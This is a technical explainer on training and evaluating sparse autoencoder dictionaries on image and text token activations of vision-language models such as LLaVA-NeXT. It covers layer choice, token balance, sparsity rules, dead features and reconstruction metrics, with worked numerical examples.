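# Sparse autoencoders trained on activations of vision-language models

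## Vision-language models, sparse autoencoders and the purpose of a joint dictionary

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images along with text. Most open ones connect a separately pretrained image encoder and language model through a small network called the projector.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network used to examine what happens inside such a model. As the model runs, each layer produces vectors of several thousand numbers, which people cannot interpret directly. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector by adding up a few directions from a long list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and its entries features. They name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active, such as buses, the colour red or lettering on street signs.

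A joint, or multimodal, dictionary is trained on activations from inputs that contain both images and text, to describe both with one set of features. If the same feature is active on the part of a photograph that shows a bus and on the word "bus", that is some evidence that the language model handles the two alike. The dictionary should also show when the picture and the word activate separate features.

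### One image and one question

Much of the work on these dictionaries uses LLaVA or one of its successors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that takes an image and text as input, such as a photograph of a red bus with the question "What colour is the bus?"

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which takes in the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels. Its image encoder is a transformer from the CLIP family, networks trained to match images with their captions. The encoder divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square, and turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It combines information from all the patches as it does this, so the vector for a patch on the bus's door already contains some information about the rest of the street.

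The projector, a two-layer network, then maps each vector to the width that the language model expects. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports an input of 576 × 1,024 and an output of 576 × 5,120. The width of 5,120 is for the 13-billion-parameter language model; the 7-billion-parameter one uses 4,096. These 576 output vectors are the image tokens. The language model's ordinary embedding table turns the words of the question into text tokens of the same width, and the two sets form one sequence, usually with the image first. Each layer of the language model then applies the same weights at every position. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, compared with 24 in the encoder, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token. If the model answers correctly, "red" has the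 highest probability.

When the image comes before the question, the image tokens receive no information from it, as *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out. In a language model of this type, each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The image tokens' vectors are therefore the same whether the user asks about the colour of the bus or about its driver, and anything that depends on the question can appear only at the text tokens.

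Anyone building a dictionary can't assume that the image comes before the text, though. The original LLaVA's developers randomly placed the image before or after the first question during training, and *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes that in practice the image tokens often sit in the middle of the instruction. Text that comes before the image affects the image-token activations. So two dictionaries trained on prompts that place the image differently learn from different image-token activations, even if the photographs are the same.

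Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, to fit its output to the language model's input space. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) credits this instruction tuning, more than the architecture, with most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour. The tuning also changes the language model's weights, so a dictionary made for the original language model no longer fits exactly.

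The design remains popular, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) studies it in the Qwen-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA families. The number of image tokens is not always 576. LLaVA-NeXT, the model used for the first multimodal dictionaries, produces more because it cuts larger images into tiles and encodes each tile separately. InstructBLIP, an older design with a different connector, passes on only 32.

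### The residual stream and superposition

At each token position, the language model maintains one running vector. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention heads move information from one position's stream to another's, which is how the colour of the bus gets from the image tokens to the position where the model produces its answer.

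In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, image information seems to transfer to the text tokens fairly early. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) zeroed the residual stream at all image positions, one layer at a time, and scored the resulting image descriptions. Scores fell drastically when they did this in the early layers but barely changed after layer 12. The scores measured the text's coherence, which is not quite the same as its accuracy, but the result is a good reason to want a dictionary that covers both text and image tokens.

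The individual numbers in the residual stream don't stand for anything, since one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave the same. Neurons inside a layer's MLP (the part that processes each position separately) are better candidates for reading one by one, because a nonlinearity acts on each of them individually, but they often have no single clear meaning either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

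The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between the directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

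A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Features that use nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. This interference is tolerable only while few features are active at once. The toy networks prove that superposition can occur, but the same paper calls it very unclear how much of their behaviour carries over to large models.

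Superposition may not fully explain why a single neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it is on for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training would therefore favour the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing here is in superposition. Either way, it makes sense to look for features as directions in activation space and not to expect those directions to line up with neurons.

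### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover those directions from enough examples. The method below follows *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), whose recipe Rajaram and colleagues applied almost unchanged to LLaVA-NeXT.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual-stream vector at one token, with $D$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $F$ features, with $F$ several times larger than $D$. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

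$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features' decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

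$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activations and so pushes most features to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making all the activations tiny and all the directions long, without changing the reconstruction.

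In a made-up example with three dimensions and four features, an image token on the side of the bus has $\mathbf{x} = (3.1,\ 1.3,\ 1.65)$. For simplicity, each encoder vector equals the matching decoder direction, every encoder bias is −0.1, and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero.

| Feature | Direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ | $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ | With bias | Activation $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bus" | (1, 0, 0) | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
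| "red" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| "lettering" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| "grass" | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.82 | −0.92 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 3.0\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.0\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

The error vector is (0.1, 0.1, 0.05), and its squared length is 0.0225. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.2 × (3.0 + 2.0) = 1.0, for a total loss of 1.0225.

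Raising the two activations to 3.1 and 2.1 would reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ better, with a squared error of 0.0025, but would increase the total to 1.0425. So this kind of penalty makes activations systematically a little too small. It also keeps "lettering" at zero, because activating that feature at 0.05 would reduce the error by 0.0025 but increase the penalty by 0.01. The later TopK and JumpReLU variants control sparsity in other ways.

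The loss rewards compact reconstruction. It has no term for meaning, the difference between images and text, or the model's final answer, so researchers have to test separately whether the features make sense to people and whether the model uses them. *Through the LENS* (2026) raises the more basic concern that one fixed set of directions for all inputs can miss structure that is simple only within one region of the activation space.

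### Image encoder or language model

To build a dictionary, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model with its weights frozen, records the vectors at the token positions and trains the autoencoder on them. This method works on any network, including CLIP, which places images and captions in a common space but doesn't generate text. CLIP on its own can also be called a "vision-language model", which has caused some confusion.

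Pach, Karthik and colleagues use the term in that sense in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained dictionaries on CLIP's image encoder and several others, and obtained features much more focused on single concepts than the encoders' neurons. They then inserted a CLIP dictionary into LLaVA, between the encoder and the projector, and set one feature to a chosen value at every image position. This added the corresponding concept to LLaVA's text or removed it, without any change to the language model.

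A dictionary trained on the encoder can change the answer, but it can't describe what happens after the projector. It also covers no text tokens, so it can't be used to compare a picture of a bus with the word "bus". The language model also changes the image representation considerably. Liu, Kamath and colleagues took the vectors that attention reads from image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and tested how well they support visual tasks without further training of the model. On matching corresponding points between two images, the projected encoder output scored 36.9 and the best vector inside the language model scored 46.1. The second score is the best over all heads and layers, which somewhat favors the language model, but the language model scored higher on all six tasks. On segmentation tasks, the information increased until about layer 15 and then dropped steeply.

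Correct information can also be present in the language model without being reflected in its answer. The same study found this for a third of the art-style questions in BLINK, a visual perception benchmark. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) collects similar findings, along with work in which the vectors at image tokens become more word-like from layer to layer. A dictionary trained on the language-model layers covers these vectors as they change, as well as the text tokens where image and question meet. An encoder dictionary is still better for finding out what the encoder captured. If no "bus" feature is active at layer 16, we can't determine from the layer-16 dictionary alone whether the encoder failed, something went wrong later, or the dictionary has a gap.

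### From text dictionaries to multimodal ones

The first dictionaries for language models were trained on text. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. Some of these features were active on images, although the dictionaries' training data contained no images.

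Late in 2024, Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, using the image-and-text data the model had been tuned on. They claim to be the first to label such features automatically. In 2025, Rajaram and colleagues trained dictionaries at five depths of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. In 2026, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, covered three model families, starting each time from a dictionary that others had already trained on text.

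Researchers who want a joint dictionary can reuse a text dictionary as it stands, adapt one by further training, or train a new one. Reuse takes almost no extra work but assumes that image tokens resemble text tokens closely enough for the dictionary to work on both. Training a new dictionary from random values avoids this assumption, but Rajaram and colleagues stress that the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its dataset, and that image and text tokens need balancing. Batra and colleagues add that a dictionary trained directly on multimodal activations mixes features inherited from the language model with features that multimodal training altered. Adapting a text dictionary allows researchers to compare each feature before and after the adaptation.

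A dictionary of this size has too many features for people to label by hand, and a label that fits the few images that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the rest. The share of features reported to respond to both images and text depends on what counts as responding. Being active somewhere in both is a much weaker condition than being active on the same concept in both. A feature can also track buses perfectly without influencing what the model writes about them. Testing for that influence requires changing the feature while the model runs and comparing the answers.

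## Training a dictionary on image and text tokens

Training a joint dictionary requires choosing a model, a layer, the inputs, the number of features, and how many features may be active on one token. Published recipes differ widely on all of these choices. For two models in the LLaVA-NeXT family, one group ended up with about 5 active features per token and another used 256. Most papers give reasons for only a few of their settings, and those reasons vary in strength.

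### Model and layer

The research question usually determines which vision-language model to use. When it doesn't, a good choice is one whose language model already has a published text dictionary to start from. Batra and colleagues chose LLaVA-MORE (built on Llama 3.1), PaliGemma 2 (Gemma 2) and InternVL3.5-2B (Qwen3) for this reason.

The layer is harder to choose, and many recipes use one near the middle. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 16 of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) uses layer 16 of Qwen-VL-Chat, on the hypothesis that the representation is most abstract there.

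Zhang and colleagues trained small dictionaries at layers 8, 25 and 32 of their model and measured how well the features' labels matched the image regions where the features were active. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40, so late features seem easier to name. But when Rajaram and colleagues zeroed the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, it made little difference after layer 12. If the same holds for Zhang and colleagues' model, their layer-25 features could describe the picture accurately at the image tokens and still have little to do with the answer. For explaining answers, somewhere around layers 8 to 16 of a 32-layer model is probably better. Rajaram and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by training at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, which takes five times the compute of training at one layer.

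### Data

Captioned images are useful because the text describes the picture, so the concept "bus" appears at both image and text tokens of the same input. Rajaram and colleagues used ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images, for this pairing. Zhang and colleagues used the 779,000 instruction samples from LLaVA-NeXT's own fine-tuning and formatted them exactly as in fine-tuning, which brings the activations close to those of normal use. Lou and colleagues took 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web documents that alternate images and text. Web text is more varied than captions but less like a conversation with a user. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses synthetic data, which lets researchers control the content but makes it risky to apply the dictionary to ordinary photographs.

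A dictionary can fail badly when its training data differs from the data it is used on. Rajaram and colleagues ran their model on multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. Accuracy dropped slightly when they replaced activations at only the image tokens, and fell to near chance when they replaced them at all tokens. They attribute the near-chance result to the training text, which was mostly captions with simple instructions. This is plausible, since the same dictionaries did fairly well on held-out captions. But five active features may also be too few to represent the text of a complicated question, and the experiment doesn't test the two explanations separately.

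### Token balance

An image takes up hundreds of positions and a question only a few dozen, so image tokens outnumber text tokens unless researchers intervene. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) report 28.4 million image tokens and 3.2 million text tokens for 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a visual question-answering dataset, or about 568 image tokens and 64 text tokens per pair. The imbalance is greater in models that cut images into tiles. A full image plus four tiles, at 576 tokens each, makes 2,880 image tokens, which is about 98 per cent of the total when the text has 64 tokens.

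Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so in the VQAv2 run the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{28.4}{31.6}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \frac{3.2}{31.6}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} \approx 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

Suppose two dictionaries have the following errors (the numbers are made up):

| Dictionary | Image-token error | Text-token error | Average at 90:10 | Average at 50:50 |
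|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.125 |

A has the lower loss on the unbalanced mix, although its error on text is four times as large as B's, and B has the lower loss on the balanced mix. When image and text tokens are mixed 90:10, a feature active on 1 per cent of text tokens has to reduce the error about nine times as much per use as one active on 1 per cent of image tokens to lower the loss by the same amount. A dictionary trained on this mix will therefore tend to have many features that distinguish finely between image patches and rather coarse features for words. The imbalance is greater if the vectors at image tokens are also longer than those at text tokens, because longer vectors tend to produce larger squared errors.

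The simplest remedy is to sample equal numbers of image and text tokens. In the VQAv2 run, this would mean keeping all the text tokens and a random ninth of the image tokens, or about 64 per image. That discards 25 million tokens, but neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the share of information lost is smaller than the share of tokens discarded. Researchers can make up for the loss with more images. Rajaram and colleagues drew random image and text tokens and shuffled them together. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) also uses equal numbers, which is easy because CLIP produces a single vector per image or caption.

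Another option is to keep every token and multiply the text-token loss by nine. But VQAv2 questions are mostly under ten words long, so many of those 64 text tokens are probably the prompt's fixed wording, and the extra weight would go largely to fitting the same few phrases. Image-token activations also repeat, because VQAv2 asks several questions about each photograph, and when the image comes first in the prompt, its activations are identical for each question.

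Masking goes further than weighting because only errors at chosen positions count towards the loss, though the autoencoder still processes the whole sequence. Naghashyar and colleagues trained image-only and text-only versions this way. A text-only mask trains the dictionary to describe text tokens in the presence of an image, but not to describe the image tokens.

Equal numbers of image and text tokens are a sensible default for training a joint dictionary. At any ratio, though, the number of features that respond to text depends partly on how much text was in the training data, so anyone who publishes that number should also report the ratio.

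### Dictionary size

Most recipes use 8 to 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Larger dictionaries take more memory and compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a dictionary with 131,072 features has 537 million weights in the encoder and as many in the decoder, which together is more than an eighth of the model's size.

Zhang and colleagues chose a dictionary of 131,072 features because they wanted fine distinctions, such as separate features for school buses and double-deckers instead of a single "bus" feature. They then tried 262,144 and saw no decrease in the loss. Lou and colleagues tried several sizes and found that only around 30,000 features were ever active. Their final dictionaries had 65,536 features for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 131,072 for Chameleon-7B, which converts images into discrete tokens and has no projector.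 More than half of the first dictionary and about three quarters of the second therefore went unused.

The models may contain more concepts than the 30,000 or 130,000 these results suggest, because rare features need a lot of data and Lou and colleagues trained on only about 123 million tokens. With roughly that much data, about 32,000 features is a reasonable starting size, and a larger dictionary makes sense only if the number of features in use keeps growing.

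### The sparsity rule

The sparsity rule determines which of the encoder's scores, $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$, become activations. The original rule, used in the bus example, is ReLU with an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the activations.

For a simple case, one can work out exactly how much this penalty shrinks the activations. Take a feature whose decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the other active directions, and let $a = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$. Training minimises $(a - f_i)^2 + \lambda f_i$, and the minimum is at

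$$f_i = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

For the "bus" feature, $a$ was 3.1 and $\lambda$ was 0.2, which gives the activation of 3.0. Every active feature loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their activation. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) cites this shrinkage as a drawback of the L1 penalty.

The coefficient $\lambda$ is also hard to carry over from one model to another. If all activations double, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ has a weaker effect. Rajaram and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ and got about 5 active features per token. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* reports about 40 with $\lambda = 0.05$. Researchers have to tune $\lambda$ for each model and layer, unless they first rescale the activations to a standard size.

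TopK, which OpenAI researchers applied to language models in 2024, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of features:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$ and no biases, the bus token would activate "bus" at 3.1 and "red" at 2.1, without shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, so a patch of plain sky gets as many as a patch with a driver's face behind a lettered windscreen. With $k = 3$, the "lettering" feature would also be active on the bus token, at a meaningless 0.05. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, which fixes only the average number per token.

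JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, "bus" and "red" would keep their full strength, "lettering" would stay at zero, and a sky token could have just one active feature. Training adjusts the thresholds and pushes the average number of active features towards a target. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so ordinary gradients don't work for adjusting it. Training instead uses an approximation called a straight-through estimator.

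When the number of active features can vary between tokens, researchers should report the average separately for image and text tokens. In a mix of 90% image tokens and 10% text tokens, an overall L0 of 50 could mean an average of 54 active features on image tokens and only 14 on text tokens.

TopK is probably the easiest rule for a first joint dictionary, since it needs no tuning of $\lambda$. With a warm start, the choice is mostly already made, because the published text dictionary comes with a rule. Batra and colleagues kept TopK for their Llama and Qwen dictionaries and JumpReLU for Gemma.

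The number of active features may matter more than the rule for selecting them. Zhang and colleagues set $k$ to 256 to roughly match the number in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. When 256 features are active on each of several hundred image tokens, a feature is much more likely to be active somewhere in both an image and its caption than when only 5 are active per token. Two dictionaries can therefore differ greatly in how many features appear to respond to both images and text, even if the underlying models represent them in much the same way.

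### Training length

Lou and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or 123 million in total. Rajaram and colleagues used 1.5 billion, and *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports about 28 billion activations for its run on Qwen2-VL-7B. Naghashyar and colleagues used only 31.6 million with a warm start.

Reconstruction stops improving fairly early. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 500-million-token run on an image-encoder layer of Qwen3-VL. The dictionary explained 93 per cent of the variance after 13 million tokens and 99.5 per cent after 102 million, and the remaining 400 million tokens added less than 0.1 percentage points. This curve barely reflects rare features, though. A concept that occurs on one token in a million provides only about 100 examples in 100 million tokens, and learning it hardly changes the average error, so a flat loss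 curve is a reason to stop training only if one is interested in common features.

The order of the tokens also matters. A batch of 4,096 image tokens in their original order would come from about seven untiled images, so each training step would depend heavily on the content of those seven images. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* draws its batches from a large randomised buffer. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which covers image encoders, shuffles the patches before training to reduce correlations due to their position in the image.

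The main published recipes compare as follows. A dash means that the entry is open.

| Source | Model and layers | Features | Rule and active features per token | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B, 25 | 131,072 | TopK, 256 | 779,000 instruction samples |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B, 8 to 24 | about 32,000 | ReLU + L1, about 5 | ShareGPT4V, 1.5 billion tokens |
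| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 16 | 65,536 | ReLU + L1, 192.5 | 100,000 Obelics samples |
| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon-7B, 8 | 131,072 | ReLU + L1, 50.1 | 100,000 Obelics samples |
| Naghashyar and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE, all layers | about 1 million in total | TopK, 50 | 50,000 VQAv2 pairs |
| Batra and colleagues | PaliGemma 2, all layers | about 416,000 in total | JumpReLU, target 50 | 50,000 VQAv2 pairs |
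| *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-8B, 21 | 32,768 | TopK, 32 | synthetic data |
| *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* | Qwen-VL-Chat, 16 | 32,768 | ReLU + L1, about 40 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5 to 20 | 32 times the model's width | TopK, 256 | – |

### Dead features, padding and background patches

A feature that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and has no way to recover. Researchers call it dead. Zhang and colleagues, like Liao and colleagues, counter this with an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features on whatever the active ones have failed to reconstruct. If $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the remaining error and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is an attempt to rebuild it from the highest-scoring dead features, the loss becomes

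$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\|^2$$

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which is about models that control robots from images and instructions, uses 512 dead features for the second term and sets $\alpha$ to 1/32.

In a joint dictionary, a single threshold for dead features can misclassify features that are active only on text. Lou and colleagues' settings include a threshold of one in 10,000. Suppose a feature is active on one text token in 2,000, a reasonable rate for a specific word, and never on image tokens. If 90 per cent of the tokens are image tokens, the feature is active on only one token in 20,000 overall, and this threshold would wrongly class it as dead. It is safer to count activations on image and text tokens separately.

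Padding causes a different problem. Batches of texts with unequal lengths contain filler positions, which have activations like any other position. Images can also be padded. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* fits each image into a 336 by 336 pixel square and fills the rest with neutral gray. A 4:3 photograph then covers 18 of the 24 rows of patches, and the other six rows produce 144 gray image tokens, more than twice the 64 text tokens of an average VQAv2 pair. Unless researchers exclude these positions from the loss, training will put more weight on fitting the gray padding than the text.

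Sky, grass and walls are harder to deal with because they are real content. They fill many similar patches in many photographs, so, like image tokens in general, they account for a large share of the loss. One could sample fewer patches from each image or skip near-duplicates, but skipping them could lose information, since the vector at a patch of sky may contain something about a bus below it.

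Liao and colleagues point to a related problem. An ordinary autoencoder treats each patch as a separate item, like a word, and doesn't account for the fact that neighbouring patches often belong to one object. In their example, a feature for a park bench is also active on the grass. They also measured how similar a feature's strongest examples are to each other, and their ordinary dictionary at layer 15 scored 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text.

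To fix this, they divide each image into regions based on the attention and distance between patches, and add two penalties. One discourages a feature from being active in several regions, and the other encourages the patches within a region to use the same few features. At layer 15, the average overlap between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, with fewer active features per token. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test and the penalties use regions from the same grouping method. An improvement on independently drawn object outlines would be more convincing.

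### SAE++ and concepts at several levels

An ordinary dictionary has no hierarchy. It may contain features for trucks and jeeps, but no entry records that both are vehicles. Zhao and colleagues add a hierarchy with a second autoencoder that takes the first one's decoder directions as input. This is possible because a decoder direction has as many dimensions as the activation vector it helps to rebuild.

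The first autoencoder works as usual and has $F$ decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_j$. The second rebuilds each of them as $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_j$ from a few directions of its own. With TopK at both levels, the joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\|\mathbf{d}_j - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_j\|^2$$

with the first term averaged over tokens. Each first-level feature then belongs to whichever second-level feature is most active on its direction. If "truck" and "jeep" both activate the same second-level feature most strongly, they form a group. Both autoencoders train together, so the second term also changes the first-level directions and favours ones that are easy to group. Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 first-level features, of which 6 are active per token, and 10,000 second-level features, of which 2 are active per direction.

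Zhao and colleagues argue that feeding the first autoencoder's activations into the second loses too much information. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 6 active features out of 20,000, but only about $5 \times 10^7$ ways to choose 2 out of 10,000. The second code would have to distinguish most of the combinations by tiny differences in activation strength, and they prove that decoders that don't react sharply to such differences can't do this. The main existing alternative is the Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first few features have to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger set that includes them has to do the same, and so on, so a bad early feature is part of every larger set.

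The researchers trained a dictionary on a language-model layer only for LLaVA-1.5-13B, at layer 39 of 40. For Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, they trained the dictionaries on the image encoder. The score is the average similarity between the images that activate the features of one group, with a maximum of 1. On LLaVA, SAE++ scored between 0.78 and 0.97 on four image datasets, compared with 0.75 to 0.96 for Matryoshka autoencoders. SAE++ led clearly on ImageNet (0.90 against 0.75) and COCO (0.94 against 0.81), and slightly on the other two. Flat TopK dictionaries scored 0.24 to 0.40, but they have no groups, so the researchers had to construct some by linking two separately trained dictionaries.

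A high score doesn't guarantee a useful hierarchy. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the measure doesn't penalize duplicates, so a group of four near-identical truck features would score better than a group with a truck, a jeep and a bus. The median group on LLaVA scored between 0.95 and 1.00, about what one would expect if many groups consisted of near-copies.

It is also unclear how much the second autoencoder contributes. On the Qwen3-VL encoder with ImageNet images, replacing it with a standard clustering algorithm lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.70, yet the same kind of clustering scored 0.16 on an ordinary TopK dictionary. Joint training may explain part of this gap by moving related first-level directions closer together. It can't explain all of it, because the score was still 0.63 when the researchers stopped the second level from influencing the first.

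The more practical advantage over a flat dictionary is that researchers can change a whole group of features at once. In captions from Qwen3-VL, raising every feature in a group introduced the intended concept 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the best single feature and 11 per cent without any change. Lowering the group removed the concept 40 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the single feature. These interventions were all in the image encoder. The LLaVA dictionary is poorly suited to repeating them at the image tokens, because at most one layer after layer 39 could carry the change to the answer. A test at a middle layer, with varied text instead of Zhao and colleagues' single fixed prompt, would show whether the method also helps with joint dictionaries.

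## Checking that the dictionary is faithful to both kinds of token

A trained dictionary can have a low average reconstruction error and still be useless for text tokens, so every test should give separate results for image and text tokens. Every test should also use held-out inputs. It makes sense to start with reconstruction error, the number of active features and the share of dead features, which need only stored activations. Loss recovered and benchmark accuracy take more compute because they require running the model with the dictionary inserted.

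### Reconstruction error

The raw squared error depends on how long the activation vectors are, so it can't be compared between layers. The fraction of variance unexplained corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always outputs the average vector scores 1. Some papers instead report 1 − FVU, called the explained variance or $R^2$.

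The FVU for text tokens requires computing the error, the variance and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ on text tokens alone. Otherwise the denominator also includes the distance between the average image token and the average text token, which a dictionary can capture with very few features. In the following made-up example, the squared distance between the two averages is 200.

| | Image tokens | Text tokens | Pooled at 90:10 | Pooled at 50:50 |
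|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5 | 12 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Variance | 100 | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| FVU | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.052 | 0.077 |

With 90 per cent image tokens and 10 per cent text tokens, the variance within the two groups contributes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 to the pooled variance, and the distance between their averages adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 = 18, for a total of 110. The pooled FVU is very low even though the dictionary misses 60 per cent of the variance of the text tokens. Evaluating on equal numbers of image and text tokens barely helps, because the image tokens still have five times the variance.

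A few very long vectors can distort the result in the same way. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which covers vision encoders only, gives separate figures for outlier tokens with unusually long vectors. For the 336-pixel CLIP encoder, the FVU was 0.115 over all tokens and 0.028 on the outliers, so it must have been above 0.115 on ordinary patches. In language models, the first token in each sequence often has an extremely long vector. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues removed this token and dropped all activations longer than ten times a reference length.

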